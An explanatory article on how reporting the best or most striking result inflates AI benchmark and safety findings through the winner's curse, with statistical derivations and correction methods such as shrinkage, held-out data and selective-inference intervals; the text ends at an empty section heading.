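# Selection on extreme results in AI evaluation: how picking the best or worst outcome produces spurious capability and safety findings

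## What goes wrong when the most extreme result is the one reported?

Selection on extremes means choosing which result to report because it is unusually high, low or striking. It is common in AI evaluation. For example, a company announces its best test score, or a safety researcher publishes the most alarming conversation out of thousands. A result depends partly on what the system can do or tends to do and partly on luck, so choosing the most extreme result also selects for luck. Repeating the measurement therefore usually gives a less extreme result.

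Coin tosses show the effect in isolation. If you toss 100 fair coins ten times each, each coin gets five heads on average, but some will get many more by chance. The best coin averages 8.75 heads. It usually gets eight or nine, and about one time in eleven, at least one coin lands heads on all ten tosses.

If we toss the winning coin ten more times, we get about five heads. The coin hasn't changed, and it was never biased toward heads. It won because of luck in the first round, and that luck doesn't carry over to the second. The worst of the hundred coins moves the other way, from an average of 1.25 heads to about five.

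The coin's *true score* is 50% heads, the average it would reach over unlimited tosses. An AI system's true score is the average it would get over unlimited questions and attempts of the same kind. *Noise* is the gap between the true score and any one measured score, and the *standard error* is the typical size of that gap. For an average of n independent results, the standard error is the standard deviation of a single result divided by √n. For ten tosses of a fair coin, that is 0.5/√10, or about 16 percentage points. An AI system with a true score of 80% will typically land about 1.8 points away from 80 on a 500-question test.

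A result chosen for being extreme tends to be less extreme when measured again. This is called *regression to the mean*, and here it is the fall from 8.75 heads towards five on the second round. The *winner's curse* is the average amount by which the winner's observed score exceeds its true score, which here is 3.75 heads.

Selecting the highest of 100 scores introduces a bias, even if each measurement is unbiased on its own. Each observed score is x = t + e, where t is the true score and e is the noise. For a coin chosen in advance, e averages zero, so x is an unbiased estimate of t. For the coin with the highest x, e averages more than zero, because a large positive e helps a coin reach the top.

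Fair coins are the extreme case. They don't differ at all, so the winner's whole lead is luck and disappears when the coins are flipped again. If a few of the coins were biased, the top coin would probably be one of them, and it would lose only part of its lead. AI systems do differ, often by a lot. How much of a given lead is luck depends on how many candidates were compared, how much they really differ and how long the test was.

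### Heights, blood pressure and oil leases

In *Regression towards Mediocrity in Hereditary Stature* (1886), Francis Galton compared the heights of 928 adult children with those of their parents, 205 couples. He multiplied every woman's height by 1.08 to put the sexes on one scale, then averaged each couple's heights into a single "mid-parent" height. The population average was 68¼ inches. Children's heights were on average two-thirds as far from that figure as their mid-parent height was, so couples three inches above average had children about two inches above it.

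Galton's explanation was ancestry. A child inherits from remote ancestors as well as from parents, and the ancestors taken together are average, so they dilute the parents' height the way water dilutes wine. But Galton also read his table in the other direction, and found that a man three inches above average had a mid-parent only about one inch above. Nobody inherits height from their children, so ancestry can't be what drives the pattern. Galton saw the reason: people of near-average height are so numerous that an exceptional man is more often the unusual son of ordinary parents than the ordinary son of very unusual ones. (The two fractions differ because an average of two people varies less than one person does. In units of each group's own spread, the pull is equally strong both ways.)

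Senn (2011), in *Francis Galton and regression to the mean*, stresses that this regression is a statistical phenomenon, not one specific to genetics, and that it occurs wherever two measurements agree imperfectly. He simulates 1,000 people whose blood pressure is measured twice, with no treatment in between. The group average stays near 90 both times. However, a doctor who calls back only the 285 people with a first reading above 95 will find that their average has dropped by more than 2 points, and may well credit whatever treatment they had in the meantime. The doctor never sees the people whose pressure rose from normal to high, which would have offset the drop. In AI evaluation, unpublished test runs are missing in a similar way.

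The idea of the winner's curse comes from the oil business. Ed Capen, a researcher at Atlantic Refining, later told AAPG Explorer, a petroleum geologists' magazine, that in the early 1960s the company won nearly everything it bid for at a sale of drilling leases in the Gulf of Mexico, and that paying for them strained its budget for a couple of years. Capen and his colleagues Clapp and Campbell published an explanation in 1971, and *The Winner's Curse* (Thaler, 1988) sets out their argument. Suppose a tract is worth the same to every company, and each company's experts estimate that value without systematic error. Some estimates will still be far too high and others far too low. The company with the highest estimate tends to bid the most and win, so the winner has usually overestimated the tract's value.

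Thaler also describes a classroom test by Max Bazerman and William Samuelson, who auctioned jars of coins and other small objects to business students in 48 sealed-bid auctions. Each jar was worth $8. The students' estimates averaged only $5.13, but because each jar went to the highest bidder, the average winning bid was $10.01, about $2 more than the jar was worth.

It is harder to establish whether real oil companies lost money this way. One analysis of 1,223 Gulf leases that Thaler reviews found an average loss, while another, using different assumptions about interest rates and oil prices, found that the firms would have made a profit. Kagel and Levin, in *Winner's Curse*, consider such field data very hard to interpret and give more weight to laboratory experiments. They also object to using the term loosely, as many economists do, for the gap itself. They define the curse as the bidder's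 failure to allow for the effect ("you win, you lose money, and you curse"). Work on AI evaluation follows the looser usage and measures the gap in points.

### Where selection enters AI testing

Most of the evidence on AI concerns large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants. A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers, and each question or task in it is an *item*. A *leaderboard* is a public table that ranks models by their benchmark scores. Training and testing a model both involve random choices. A *seed* is the number that fixes those choices for one run, so two runs that differ only in their seeds can end in different scores. *Variants* are closely related versions of a model that the same developer tests, which may differ in their final stage of training or their standing instructions, for example. *Red-teaming* is testing a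 system by attacking it. *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, describes it as "adversarial probing of AI systems to identify vulnerabilities".

A benchmark score depends on luck in the choice of questions as well as in the seed. A benchmark contains a few hundred of the many questions its makers could have written, and some models will happen to do better on that particular set. *New Report*, released by the US standards agency NIST in February 2026, distinguishes *benchmark accuracy*, which is performance on exactly these questions, from *generalized accuracy*, which is performance across the wider population of similar questions. Generalized accuracy is the true score in the sense used here. Its uncertainty is wider, and NIST found pairs of models that may differ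 significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. Running a model again on the same questions can therefore reduce the luck from the seed, but new questions are needed to reduce the luck from the choice of questions.

People select on extremes at four points in this process, most visibly when they choose among competing models. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 software-engineering tasks, two of the 173 entries are tied for the lead at 79.2%. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) estimate in *SOTA or Luck?* that this score is about 0.9 points too high. The bias affects the whole table, since among models of equal ability, those near the top have inflated scores and those near the bottom have deflated ones.

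Selection among the runs or variants of a single model mostly happens before outsiders see any results. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, let language models rewrite their own instructions over many rounds, keeping each rewrite that scored better on a small set of questions. When that set had 16 questions, the final score on it was 13 to 20 points higher than the accuracy on held-out questions, which were not used to choose rewrites.

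A third way to select extreme results is to choose among tasks or questions. A developer who runs a new model on twenty benchmarks and announces the three where it leads has selected for luck, even if all twenty measurements were sound. A researcher who searches hundreds of tasks for the one where performance jumps most suddenly has done the same.

The last problem is selection among anecdotes. A red team might hold 5,000 conversations with a model and publish only the most disturbing transcript, which proves that the behavior can occur but not how often. Readers need the number of conversations to distinguish a behavior that appeared once in five attempts from one that appeared once in 5,000, but they often don't get it.

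### Faults that produce similar symptoms

Scores can also be too high for reasons other than luck. Test questions may end up in the training data (contamination), which lets the model reproduce answers it has already seen. Developers may also deliberately optimize for a benchmark. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Validity*, a textbook chapter on AI measurement, gives the example of a safety benchmark that regulators adopt. Developers tune their models to its particular items, and scores rise while the real risks stay the same. The chapter treats this as a case of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops working well once people make it a target. A benchmark can also measure the wrong thing. If a test of "scientific reasoning" contains only factual recall, even a precise high score is not evidence of reasoning.

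The way to reduce an inflated score depends on what inflated it. A longer test is enough to reduce the effect of luck, because the standard error shrinks as the number of items grows. It doesn't help if the benchmark measures the wrong thing, and it helps against contamination only if the added questions haven't leaked as well. In July 2026, NIST launched a program that tests models on datasets their developers cannot see, which is meant to reduce contamination, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. But a secret test still has a finite number of questions, so ranking models by their scores still rewards luck. Xu and colleagues make this point about private benchmarks in general.

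A score inflated by either luck or contamination drops on new questions, so the drop alone doesn't show which one caused the inflation. It helps to look at models that nobody picked for their scores. Contamination inflates the score of any model that trained on the questions, including one in the middle of the table, whereas the winner's curse applies only to results that someone selected.

Selection is harder to separate from deliberate optimization. In principle, optimization changes the system, while selection changes only which system people see. Hu and Tang's loops do some of both. Each round keeps the rewrite of the instructions that did best on the same few questions, so after a dozen rounds the instructions are fitted to those questions, even though nobody intended to game the test.

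### The choice and the number

If several models took the same test and a buyer needs one of them, it is still sensible to choose the top scorer, since a high score is evidence of ability even after allowing for luck. The mistake is to treat the winning score as an unbiased estimate of how that model will perform.

Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, make the separation exact for experiments that compare several options. Suppose model A has a true score of 70 and model B a true score of 72, but on the day A gets 75 and B gets 73. The buyer picks A. A's score overstates its own true score by 5 points, which is the winner's curse as defined above. It overstates the true score of the best available model by 3. The difference, 2 points, is what Berman and colleagues call *regret*: the performance the buyer gives up by not having B. Regret depends only on which model the buyer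 picked and not at all on the number attached to it. Correcting A's 75 down to 70 after the purchase would give a better forecast and leave the regret at 2. In their simulations, simply taking the option with the highest raw average was the best way to keep regret low whenever the options really differed. (This assumes tests of similar length. A model that got 18 out of 20 is not obviously a better buy than one that got 1,750 out of 2,000.)

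Hu and Tang's experiments were a harder test of the advice, because most of the candidates in their loops were bad. After the first round, only 4 to 39% of the rewrites, depending on the setting, improved on the instructions they would replace. Even so, none of the stricter rules they tested for accepting changes reliably beat plain keep-if-better over whole runs. The simple rule was about as good as the alternatives for choosing rewrites, but the scores reported under it were off by as much as 20 points.

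*Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes the problem as a confusion between two questions. The first is which candidate looked best on the test items used in the search, and the winning score answers it correctly. The second is how well that candidate will do on new items, which the winning score usually overestimates. The second question matters more when a company decides whether a new model beats its current one by enough to justify paying for the switch, or when a safety team judges whether a model has crossed a threshold for dangerous capability. If the threshold in the example above had been 73, model A's reported score would have crossed it even though its true score was 70.

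## How much does picking the best of many inflate a score?

Suppose a developer has ten variants of a model, each with a true score of 78%, and runs all ten on a 500-question benchmark. The standard error of each score is √(0.78 × 0.22 / 500), or 1.85 percentage points. If the developer publishes only the highest score, and the variants' errors are independent, the published figure will average 80.9%, which is 2.9 points above the true score purely by luck.

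The highest of the ten scores is never below any given variant's score and is usually above it. Each variant averages 78, so the highest score must average more than 78. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), a critique of a public leaderboard, contains a short proof along similar lines. If one score has probability F of falling at or below some value, ten independent scores all do so with probability F¹⁰, which is smaller. The proof works for any noise distribution, as long as there is some noise.

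For two equal variants, you can work out the inflation by hand. The higher of two scores equals their average plus half the gap between them. The average is 78 in the long run, so the inflation is half the average gap. The difference between two independent scores has a standard deviation of √2 standard errors, and a normally distributed quantity centred on zero lies, on average, about 0.80 standard deviations from zero. The average gap is therefore about 1.13 standard errors, and the better variant's score is inflated by half of that, about 0.56 standard errors, or about one point here.

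Larger groups have no exact formula of this kind, but numerical integration gives their multipliers. *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*, a reference page, lists them. The table below applies some of them to the 500-question benchmark. Its last two columns are for variants whose errors have correlation ρ.

| Equal variants | Multiplier (standard errors) | Upper bound √(2 ln k) | Points gained, independent | Points gained, ρ = 0.46 | Points gained, ρ = 0.9 |
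|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.18 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.15 | 2.9 | 2.1 | 0.9 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 2.57 | 3.7 | 2.7 | 1.2 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 3.03 | 4.6 | 3.4 | 1.5 |

The first few variants cause most of the inflation. Going from one variant to ten adds 2.9 points, and going from ten to a hundred adds only 1.8 more. The developer would need more than 500 variants to double the inflation that ten produce.

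The slow growth comes from the bound in the third column, which de la Pena, Lin and de la Peña (2026) prove in *A Selection Premium Decomposition for the Expected Maximum of Random Walks*. Let each of k errors be normal with standard deviation σ, and pick any positive number θ. The exponential of θ times the largest error is one of k such exponentials, so it cannot exceed their sum, which averages k·exp(θ²σ²/2). Taking logarithms and dividing by θ shows that the largest error averages at most (ln k)/θ + θσ²/2. Minimizing this over θ gives σ√(2 ln k), whether or not the errors are independent. The bound is a poor estimate for small groups, because for four candidates it gives a multiplier of 1.67, while Hu and Tang put the actual multiplier at 1.03.

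The inflation is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of questions. Xu and colleagues turn this into a planning rule for benchmark designers. For ten independent variants at 78%, the rule implies that a test needs about 4,100 questions to bring the expected inflation down to one percentage point. De la Pena and colleagues show that the winner's surplus of correct answers builds up early. After 500 questions, the winner has on average about 14 more correct answers than its ability would predict. The variant leading after the first 125 questions already has half that surplus, which is 5.7 percentage points on a 125-question test.

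The multipliers assume normally distributed noise. This is a good approximation for 500 questions at 78%, but it fails for short tests on which every model does well, since a model with a true score of 97% can't score more than three points too high. Viakhirev, Borodin and Mkrtchian (2026), in *Sharp Bounds on the Winner's Bias under Independent and Nonnegatively Correlated Noise*, looked at groups of eight small classifiers that all had true scores above 95%. With eight test items each, normal noise would have produced an overstatement of 7.6 to 7.9 points, but the actual overstatement was 2.1 to 2.4. They also derive a worst case for independent noise of any shape. For the ten variants it is 3.9 points, only one point more than the 2.9 calculated for normal noise.

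### Variants that share their luck

Ten variants of one model scored on the same benchmark will not have independent errors. If the benchmark happens to contain unusually easy questions, all ten scores go up.

This shared luck does not affect which variant wins, and it averages zero over many tests, so the inflation comes only from the luck particular to each variant. If every pair of variants has the same correlation ρ between its errors, that particular luck has a standard deviation of √(1−ρ) standard errors, and the inflation is multiplied by √(1−ρ). The mathematics dates to *Moments of Order Statistics from the Equicorrelated Multivariate Normal Distribution* (Owen and Steck, 1962). *Selection Bias Correction and Effect Size Estimation under Dependence* (2014) proves that the rule also holds when the variants' true scores differ.

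With ρ = 0.46, the factor is 0.73 and the best of the ten variants gains 2.1 points. With ρ = 0.9, it gains 0.9. The correlation must be quite high to reduce the inflation much, and ρ must reach 0.75 to halve it. The value of ρ for real model families has to be measured.

Viakhirev and colleagues measured how much sharing questions reduces the inflation of the winning score. They tested one small language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, in eight configurations: with or without randomness in its answers, with or without five worked examples, and with or without step-by-step reasoning. They treated each configuration's accuracy on 4,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, as its true score. Then they simulated choosing the best configuration 20,000 times with a budget of 64 questions. The winning score averaged 3.09 points above the true score of the best configuration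 when all eight answered the same 64 questions, and 18.87 points above it when each answered eight questions of its own.

Splitting the questions among the configurations increases overstatement in two ways. Each score is based on an eighth as many questions, which makes its standard error about 2.8 times as large, and a configuration can now score higher because it was given easier questions. Across all the tasks and budgets in the study, separate questions typically produced nearly five times as much overstatement as shared ones. Public benchmarks normally give every model the same questions, so the independent column of the table usually overestimates inflation for them.

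### When some candidates really are better

The examples so far assume that all the options are equally good, which is the worst case. De la Pena and colleagues prove that, for a given amount of noise, differences in true score can only reduce the bias. The bias nearly disappears when one variant's true score is far enough above the rest.

Suppose the variants' true scores are normally distributed around 78, with a standard deviation of 1.85 points, the same as the noise. The observed scores then have a standard deviation of 2.62 points, and the best of ten averages 82.0. Ability and luck contribute equally to the spread, so each accounts for half of the winner's four-point lead over the average variant, and the winner's true score is about 80.0. The lead is bigger than before, but the inflation has fallen from 2.9 points to 2.0. If the true scores were twice as spread out as the noise, the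 inflation would be 1.3 points.

In general, the genuine share of the winner's lead over the average is τ²/(τ² + σ²), the fraction on which shrinkage corrections are based, where τ is the standard deviation of the true scores and σ is the standard error. Hu and Tang checked a version of this formula on rewritten instructions for language models. They picked the best rewrite in each round on a small set of questions and retested it on others. The predicted genuine share was off by 0.064 on average, partly because of a few disastrous rewrites that don't fit a normal distribution. With 16 questions, the genuine share ranged from 1% to 51%, depending on the model and task. A developer who doesn't know how much the candidates' true scores differ therefore can't tell from the winning score alone how much of the lead is genuine.

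Even nominally identical candidates can differ slightly. Viakhirev and colleagues trained one small image classifier sixteen times, changing only the seed, and the resulting models' true scores differed by up to 2.4 points. Luck explained most, but not all, of the best seed's apparent advantage.

When the variants' true scores differ, we can compare the winning score with the winner's own true score or with the best variant's true score. In the example with scattered true scores, the winning score is 2.0 points above the winner's true score and 1.2 points above the best variant's. The 0.8-point gap between those two true scores is regret, in Berman and colleagues' sense.

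Papers differ in what they compare the winning score with. Viakhirev and colleagues' 3.09 points is the gap between the winning score and the accuracy of the configuration that was actually best. The configuration that won was on average 0.44 points less accurate than the best one, so its score overstated its own accuracy by about 3.5 points. If all eight configurations had been equally good and the noise the same, the overstatement would have been 5.15 points, so the real differences between them reduced it by about a third.

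### Choosing among a hundred prompts

Developers often write many candidate prompts, score each on a small development set and report the winner's score. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Pipeline Selection* (2026) measures how much this inflates the score, using two small language models and three text-classification tasks. The number of prompts ranged from 1 to 100 and the development set from 20 to 200 questions. The inflation grew with the number of prompts and shrank roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of questions, as the theory predicts. On one task, sorting sentences into subjective and objective, it reached 8.8 percentage points with 100 prompts and 100 questions.

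The method is sound in outline. The study records which questions each prompt got right, then simulates selection by redrawing development sets from these results. When the simulation copied a real run of an automated prompt search, it predicted that run's bias reasonably well on all three tasks. An inflation of 0.088 (8.8 points) is also possible. A score on 100 questions has a standard error of at most 5 points, so the best of 100 independent prompts could gain up to 12.5 points.

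The paper's explanation is harder to accept. It estimates that a pool of just over 100 prompts behaves like 1.5 to 3.5 independent ones because the prompts are so alike, but even four independent prompts would gain at most 5.1 points on 100 questions, well short of 8.8. The paper also gives this similarity as a reason the bias is larger than it would be with independent prompts, but the √(1−ρ) factor makes it smaller. Another of its results fits the factor better, because a correction that treats the prompts as independent overshoots so badly that it does more harm than good. The 8.8 points are probably best taken as a high value from one task rather than what a typical developer should expect.

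Hu and Tang's measurements are more reliable because they checked every final instruction on 600 held-out questions and fixed the main analysis in advance. The overstatement was 13 to 20 points with 16 selection questions and 1 to 5 points with 256. Sixteen times as many questions should cut the inflation to about a quarter, which roughly matches these results.

They also tested GEPA, a widely used program that improves prompts automatically. With 16 validation questions, the reported gain on a question-classification task was 38.8 points, while the real gain was 19.2. On a task of sorting bank customers' queries, the reported gain was 18.8 points and the real gain was 1.2, which is indistinguishable from zero. Where the overstatement was large, it was 1.1 to 1.9 times what the best-of-k formula predicts. GEPA builds new prompts from earlier winners on the same questions, so counting only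 the final candidates misses some of the selection.

### Results that had to pass a significance test

Selection can inflate a result even when there is only one candidate. Suppose a developer tests a single new variant and keeps it only if it beats the current model. If the variant is truly worse by one standard error of the comparison, it will still sometimes win. Hu and Tang calculate that when it does, the measured difference is too favorable to the variant by an average of 1.53 standard errors.

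Statistical significance is the same kind of filter. By convention, a measured difference counts as significant if it is at least about two standard errors from zero. The probability that a real difference passes is the *power* of the test. When power is low, a real difference is too small to pass without luck, so the results that do pass are exaggerated. *Beyond Power Calculations* (Gelman and Carlin, 2014) calls this a Type M error, for magnitude. Its exaggeration ratio is the average absolute value of the significant estimates divided by the size of the true effect. At 80% power, the usual target in medical trials, the ratio is a harmless 1.12, but exaggeration becomes a problem when power is below about 50%.

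Benchmark comparisons can easily have so little power that significant differences are greatly exaggerated. If two models have true scores of 78% and 79% and independent errors on 500 questions, the standard error of the difference is about 2.6 points, so only an observed difference of more than 5 points is significant. The power is about 7%. Every significant difference is at least five times the size of the true one, and the average is about six times. About one in seven favours the wrong model. Testing both models on the same questions helps here too. At ρ = 0.9, the exaggeration falls to about a factor of two.

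Gelman and Carlin give the example of a study of nearly 3,000 Americans, which reported that very attractive parents were more likely to have daughters. Girls made up 56% of these parents' first-born children, compared with 48% for everyone else. The difference was statistically significant, with a standard error of 3.3 percentage points. But other research on the sex ratio at birth suggests that any true difference is well below one point. Even if it were a full point, the study's power would be 6%, and a significant estimate would be about eight times too large on average and have the wrong sign 19% of the time.

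The exaggeration ratio slightly overstates the problem. Jaksic, Perneger and Combescure (2026), in *Statistically significant results from low-power analyses*, point out that it ignores signs, so noise pushes it above 1 even if nobody filters the results. In one of their cases with 10% power, the ratio is about 3.5 among significant results, but it is already 1.4 among all results. They prefer to keep the signs and compare the average significant estimate with the true effect. For a medium-sized effect, this gives an overstatement of 2.9 times at 10% power, 2.1 times at 20% and 1.4 times at 50%. The two measures are almost the same from 50% power upwards, so the choice between them matters only for very weak tests, which exaggerate a lot on either measure.

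*With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) presents evidence that weak tests were common in language-processing research. Large benchmarks don't always solve the problem, because the differences people care about have become small. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) gives the example of two small open models, gemma-7B and Llama-3-8B, which score 0.46 points apart on HellaSwag, a sentence-completion benchmark with 10,042 questions. The gap is just significant under one standard test (p = 0.049) but not under another (p = 0.054). If the true gap is 0.46 points, even a benchmark this large would detect it only about half the time, and the gaps that reached significance would average roughly 1.4 times the true one.

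## How can a selected score be corrected?

Developers can correct a winning score by estimating how much of it is luck and subtracting that, or by retesting the winner on held-out questions. They can also keep the score and report a wider range of plausible true scores around it. Subtraction requires an estimate of how much the candidates' true scores differ. Retesting uses up held-out questions, and the ranges are sometimes too wide to be useful.

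### Shrinkage

*Shrinkage* moves an observed score towards the group average, and moves noisier scores further. To find the right distance, take x = t + e as before, where the true scores t of a developer's variants have average m and variance τ², and the unrelated noise e has variance σ². We predict t with m + r(x − m) and look for the best fraction r. The prediction misses t by (1 − r)(t − m) − re, and the average square of that miss is (1 − r)²τ² + r²σ². This is smallest when r = τ²/(τ² + σ²), which is the genuine share of the winner's lead given earlier. The result is:

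expected true score = group mean + r × (observed score − group mean)

Suppose the variants average 70, their true scores have a standard deviation of 1 point, and each measured score has a standard error of 2 points. Then r is 1/(1 + 4) = 0.2, and a variant that scored 74 has an expected true score of 70.8, so four-fifths of its lead over the average was probably luck. Its true score is still uncertain, with a standard deviation of 0.9 points.

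If true scores and noise are both normally distributed, the formula needs no adjustment for the number of variants. The best of a hundred has had more luck than the best of two, but it also tends to have a higher observed score, so the formula already subtracts more from it.

Shrinkage can reverse the ranking of two variants only if their tests differed in length, as with the model that got 18 out of 20 and the one that got 1,750 out of 2,000. If comparable models average 85% and their true scores have a standard deviation of 3 points, the first model's 90% shrinks to 85.6%, while the second model's 87.5% shrinks only to 87.3%.

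Developers don't usually know τ. *Empirical Bayes* methods estimate it from the scores themselves. The observed scores should have a variance of about τ² + σ². Since σ² can be calculated from the length of the test, subtracting it from the observed variance gives an estimate of τ². In the example, the observed variance should be about 5, and subtracting 4 leaves 1.

The estimate of τ² is poor with only a few variants. Even though the true value is 1, the observed variance of ten variants' scores will be below the noise variance of 4 about 38% of the time. The estimate is then negative, so the method treats it as zero and shrinks every score all the way to the group average. With a hundred variants, this happens about 7% of the time.

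Testing the variants on the same questions causes another problem, because the luck they share adds nothing to the spread between their scores. If their errors have a correlation of 0.46, the observed variance averages only 3.16, and subtracting the full 4 would suggest that the variants don't differ. Subtracting the correct amount, 2.16, gives r = 0.32 and a prediction of 71.3 for the variant that scored 74. Shrinkage can't remove the shared luck, because that luck has also moved the group average.

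The formula assumes that the winner belongs to the group. Suppose one candidate is a new kind of model with a true score of 76. It will score about 76 on the test, and the formula will predict 71.2, nearly five points too low. Berman and colleagues warn about this downward bias when one option is far better than the rest. A score of 76 is 2.7 standard deviations above the group average, which is some evidence that the model is unusual. A longer test of that model would show whether its score is really that high, because r approaches 1 as the standard error shrinks.

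### Held-out data

A developer can correct a selected score with held-out data without assuming anything about how the true scores vary. If the developer uses 250 of the benchmark's 500 questions to pick the best of the ten variants with true scores of 78%, and reports that variant's score on the other 250, the 2.9 points of inflation disappear.

Using a held-out score makes the result less precise, raising the standard error of the reported score from 1.85 points to 2.62. With ten equal variants, the held-out score is still more accurate, with a typical (root-mean-square) error of 2.6 points, compared with 3.1 for the uncorrected winning score. With only two equal variants, the uncorrected score is biased upwards by about a point, but its typical error is 1.85 points, so it is usually closer to the truth than the unbiased held-out score.

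Splitting also makes the choice less reliable, because the developer chooses using only half of the questions. If two models have true scores of 78% and 80% and independent errors, the developer picks the weaker one 22% of the time with 500 questions and 29% with 250. The average shortfall from the better model's true score rises from 0.44 to 0.58 points.

*Cross-fitting* recovers some of the lost precision. The developer picks a winner on the first half of the data and measures its score on the second, then swaps the halves and averages the two scores. But the developer may pick a different winner on each half, in which case the average doesn't estimate either winner's score.

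Held-out questions protect against selection only once. Suppose the developer dislikes the held-out score and keeps building variants and testing them on the same 250 questions until it has ten scores to choose from. The developer may still call these questions held-out, but they have become a small selection set. If the variants are equally good and their errors independent, the best of the ten scores is inflated by 1.54 × 2.62, or about 4.0 points, which is more than the 2.9 points of inflation from using all 500 questions for selection in the first place.

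### Held-out accuracy and predicted outcomes

Held-out data removes the bias when someone measures the winner on it. In business and public policy this is often impossible, because nobody can observe what would have happened under a different decision. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) surveyed 55 papers published in the journal *Management Science* over the past decade that reported gains from such decisions. All but two estimated the gains with a predictive model.

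An agency that places refugees, for example, knows where it sent people and whether they found work, but not whether they would have found work elsewhere. Researchers train a model on these records to predict each person's chance of a job in every city. They then assign people to the cities with the best predictions and report the predicted employment rate as the benefit. This selects for the model's errors, because the city with the highest prediction for a given person is often one where the model overestimates their chance.

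The model may be much less accurate on the pairings the new policy seeks out than on held-out records, which describe the agency's past placements. Accuracy on those records, the usual defense, is therefore not enough. Some papers also train one model to make the assignments and a second, on separate data, to evaluate them. This works if the errors are pure noise, but not if both models make the same systematic mistakes, for example because both are too simple or pull uncertain predictions towards zero.

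Bastani and colleagues showed the size of the problem with simulated refugees. They calibrated the simulation to the real setting but built it so that no assignment could do better than a random one. The standard method still produced estimated employment gains of around 60%, and published estimates for refugee matching range from 22% to 75%. The simulation doesn't show that the real programs are useless. After Bastani and colleagues shared their criticism privately, one group that had published such estimates remeasured its gains without a predictive model.

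This criticism does not apply to ordinary benchmark scores, because each model answers the held-out questions and its average is an unbiased measurement. It would apply more to a system that sends each question to the model predicted to answer it best. The system's predictions of success would be too high, so its developer would have to run it on new questions to measure its accuracy.

### Intervals that allow for selection

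A 95% confidence interval usually runs from 1.96 standard errors below the score to 1.96 above it. Such intervals contain the true score 95% of the time for a variant chosen in advance, but only 78% of the time for the highest-scoring of ten equally good variants with independent errors.

The simplest remedy is the *Bonferroni correction*, which divides the permitted error rate by the number of candidates. With ten variants, each interval may miss the true score only 0.5% of the time instead of 5%, so it must extend 2.81 standard errors each way. On the 500-question benchmark, that is 5.2 points instead of 3.6. All ten intervals are then simultaneously correct at least 95% of the time, so the winner's interval is too, whichever variant wins. This holds however the variants' errors are related. But the interval is just as wide when nine of the ten variants had no chance of winning, and it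 is still centered on the inflated score.

*Conditional inference* takes into account that a particular variant won. To win, the variant had to score higher than the runner-up. We therefore ask which true scores would make its observed score unsurprising among possible results above the runner-up's score. The economists Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey developed this approach for winners.

Suppose the winner scores 80 with a standard error of 2, and the runner-up scores 72. The winner was unlikely to score below 72 anyway, so accounting for the requirement that it beat the runner-up barely changes the usual interval of about 76 to 84.

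Now suppose the runner-up scores 79.9. A model with a true score of 70 would almost never reach 79.9, but when it did, it would typically exceed it by only about 0.4 points. A win by 0.1 points is therefore quite compatible with a true score of 70, and with much lower ones. The calculation gives a 95% interval from below zero to about 81. Because it conditions on the model having won, the only evidence left about the winner is its margin over the runner-up, and a narrow margin provides very little. *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (Zrnic and Fithian, 2024) cites a proof that such intervals have infinite average length.

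Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey therefore also proposed a *hybrid* interval. It first uses a small part of the permitted error (a tenth in Berman and colleagues' version) to build a wide interval that covers all the candidates at once. It then applies the conditional method only to true scores inside that wide interval. In the close race between two models, the lower end of the hybrid interval could not fall below about 74.

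*Selective inference is easier with p-values* (2024) gives a simple rule for when the conditional method is worth using. Suppose a developer wants to know whether the winner of ten variants really exceeds some target score, and computes a p-value for each variant. At the 5% level, Bonferroni requires the winner's p-value to be below 0.005, while the conditional method requires it to be below 5% of the smallest p-value among the others. If the runner-up has a p-value of 0.02, the winner needs a p-value below 0.001, which is stricter than Bonferroni. If the runner-up has 0.6, the winner only needs to be below 0.03. The conditional method is therefore worth using when the other variants are clearly below the target.

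Zrnic and Fithian's own method, the *zoom correction*, is roughly a Bonferroni correction that counts only the candidates scoring close to the winner. The simplest version starts with the Bonferroni margin for all the candidates and checks the lowest-scoring one. If that candidate trails the winner by more than four margins, the method drops it, uses up a tiny part of the permitted error and computes a smaller margin for the rest. It repeats this until the lowest-scoring remaining candidate is within four margins of the winner. The upper end of the interval has a looser rule of two margins, since the winner's score is more likely to be too high than too low. The method works for any relationship between the errors, and its interval approaches the ordinary one when one candidate is far ahead.

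This correction helps more on longer tests. With ten variants and 500 questions, four margins come to about 21 points, so a developer comparing similar variants gains nothing at the lower end. With 50,000 questions, four margins come to only two points, and many models in a public table would drop out.

In one example, Zrnic and Fithian used data from Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers, to find the set of models that could plausibly be the best. With raw win rates, Bonferroni left nine models in the set and the zoom correction left six. With a rating that accounts for the strength of each model's opponents, Bonferroni left two and the zoom correction left only the observed leader, a version of ChatGPT-4o. The conditional and hybrid methods were hard to apply here because they require knowing how the models' errors are related.

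The Bonferroni and zoom guarantees hold on average over all the models that might have won. The interval could be correct nearly always when the model most likely to win does so, and much less often for an unlikely winner, which needs more luck to win. Bakshi, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Flexible Inference for Winners with Conditional Validity*, show in a simulation that the zoom interval can be correct less often than its stated rate for a particular winner. An average guarantee may be enough for someone who tracks the top score whichever model holds it, but a buyer interested in the specific model that won needs a guarantee conditional on that model winning.

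Bakshi and colleagues correct a selected score without the enormous intervals of the standard conditional method. They add a little randomness to the choice, so the top scorer usually wins but a close rival sometimes does. Because they know exactly how they randomized, they can calculate how the selection affected the winner's score, and a narrow lead no longer leaves them with almost no information. In their simulation, the standard conditional intervals were nearly six times as long as theirs, and their choices were much better than those made with half of the data. The drawback is that a developer using this method would sometimes have to deploy the runner-up.

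### SIREN and the choice from a shortlist

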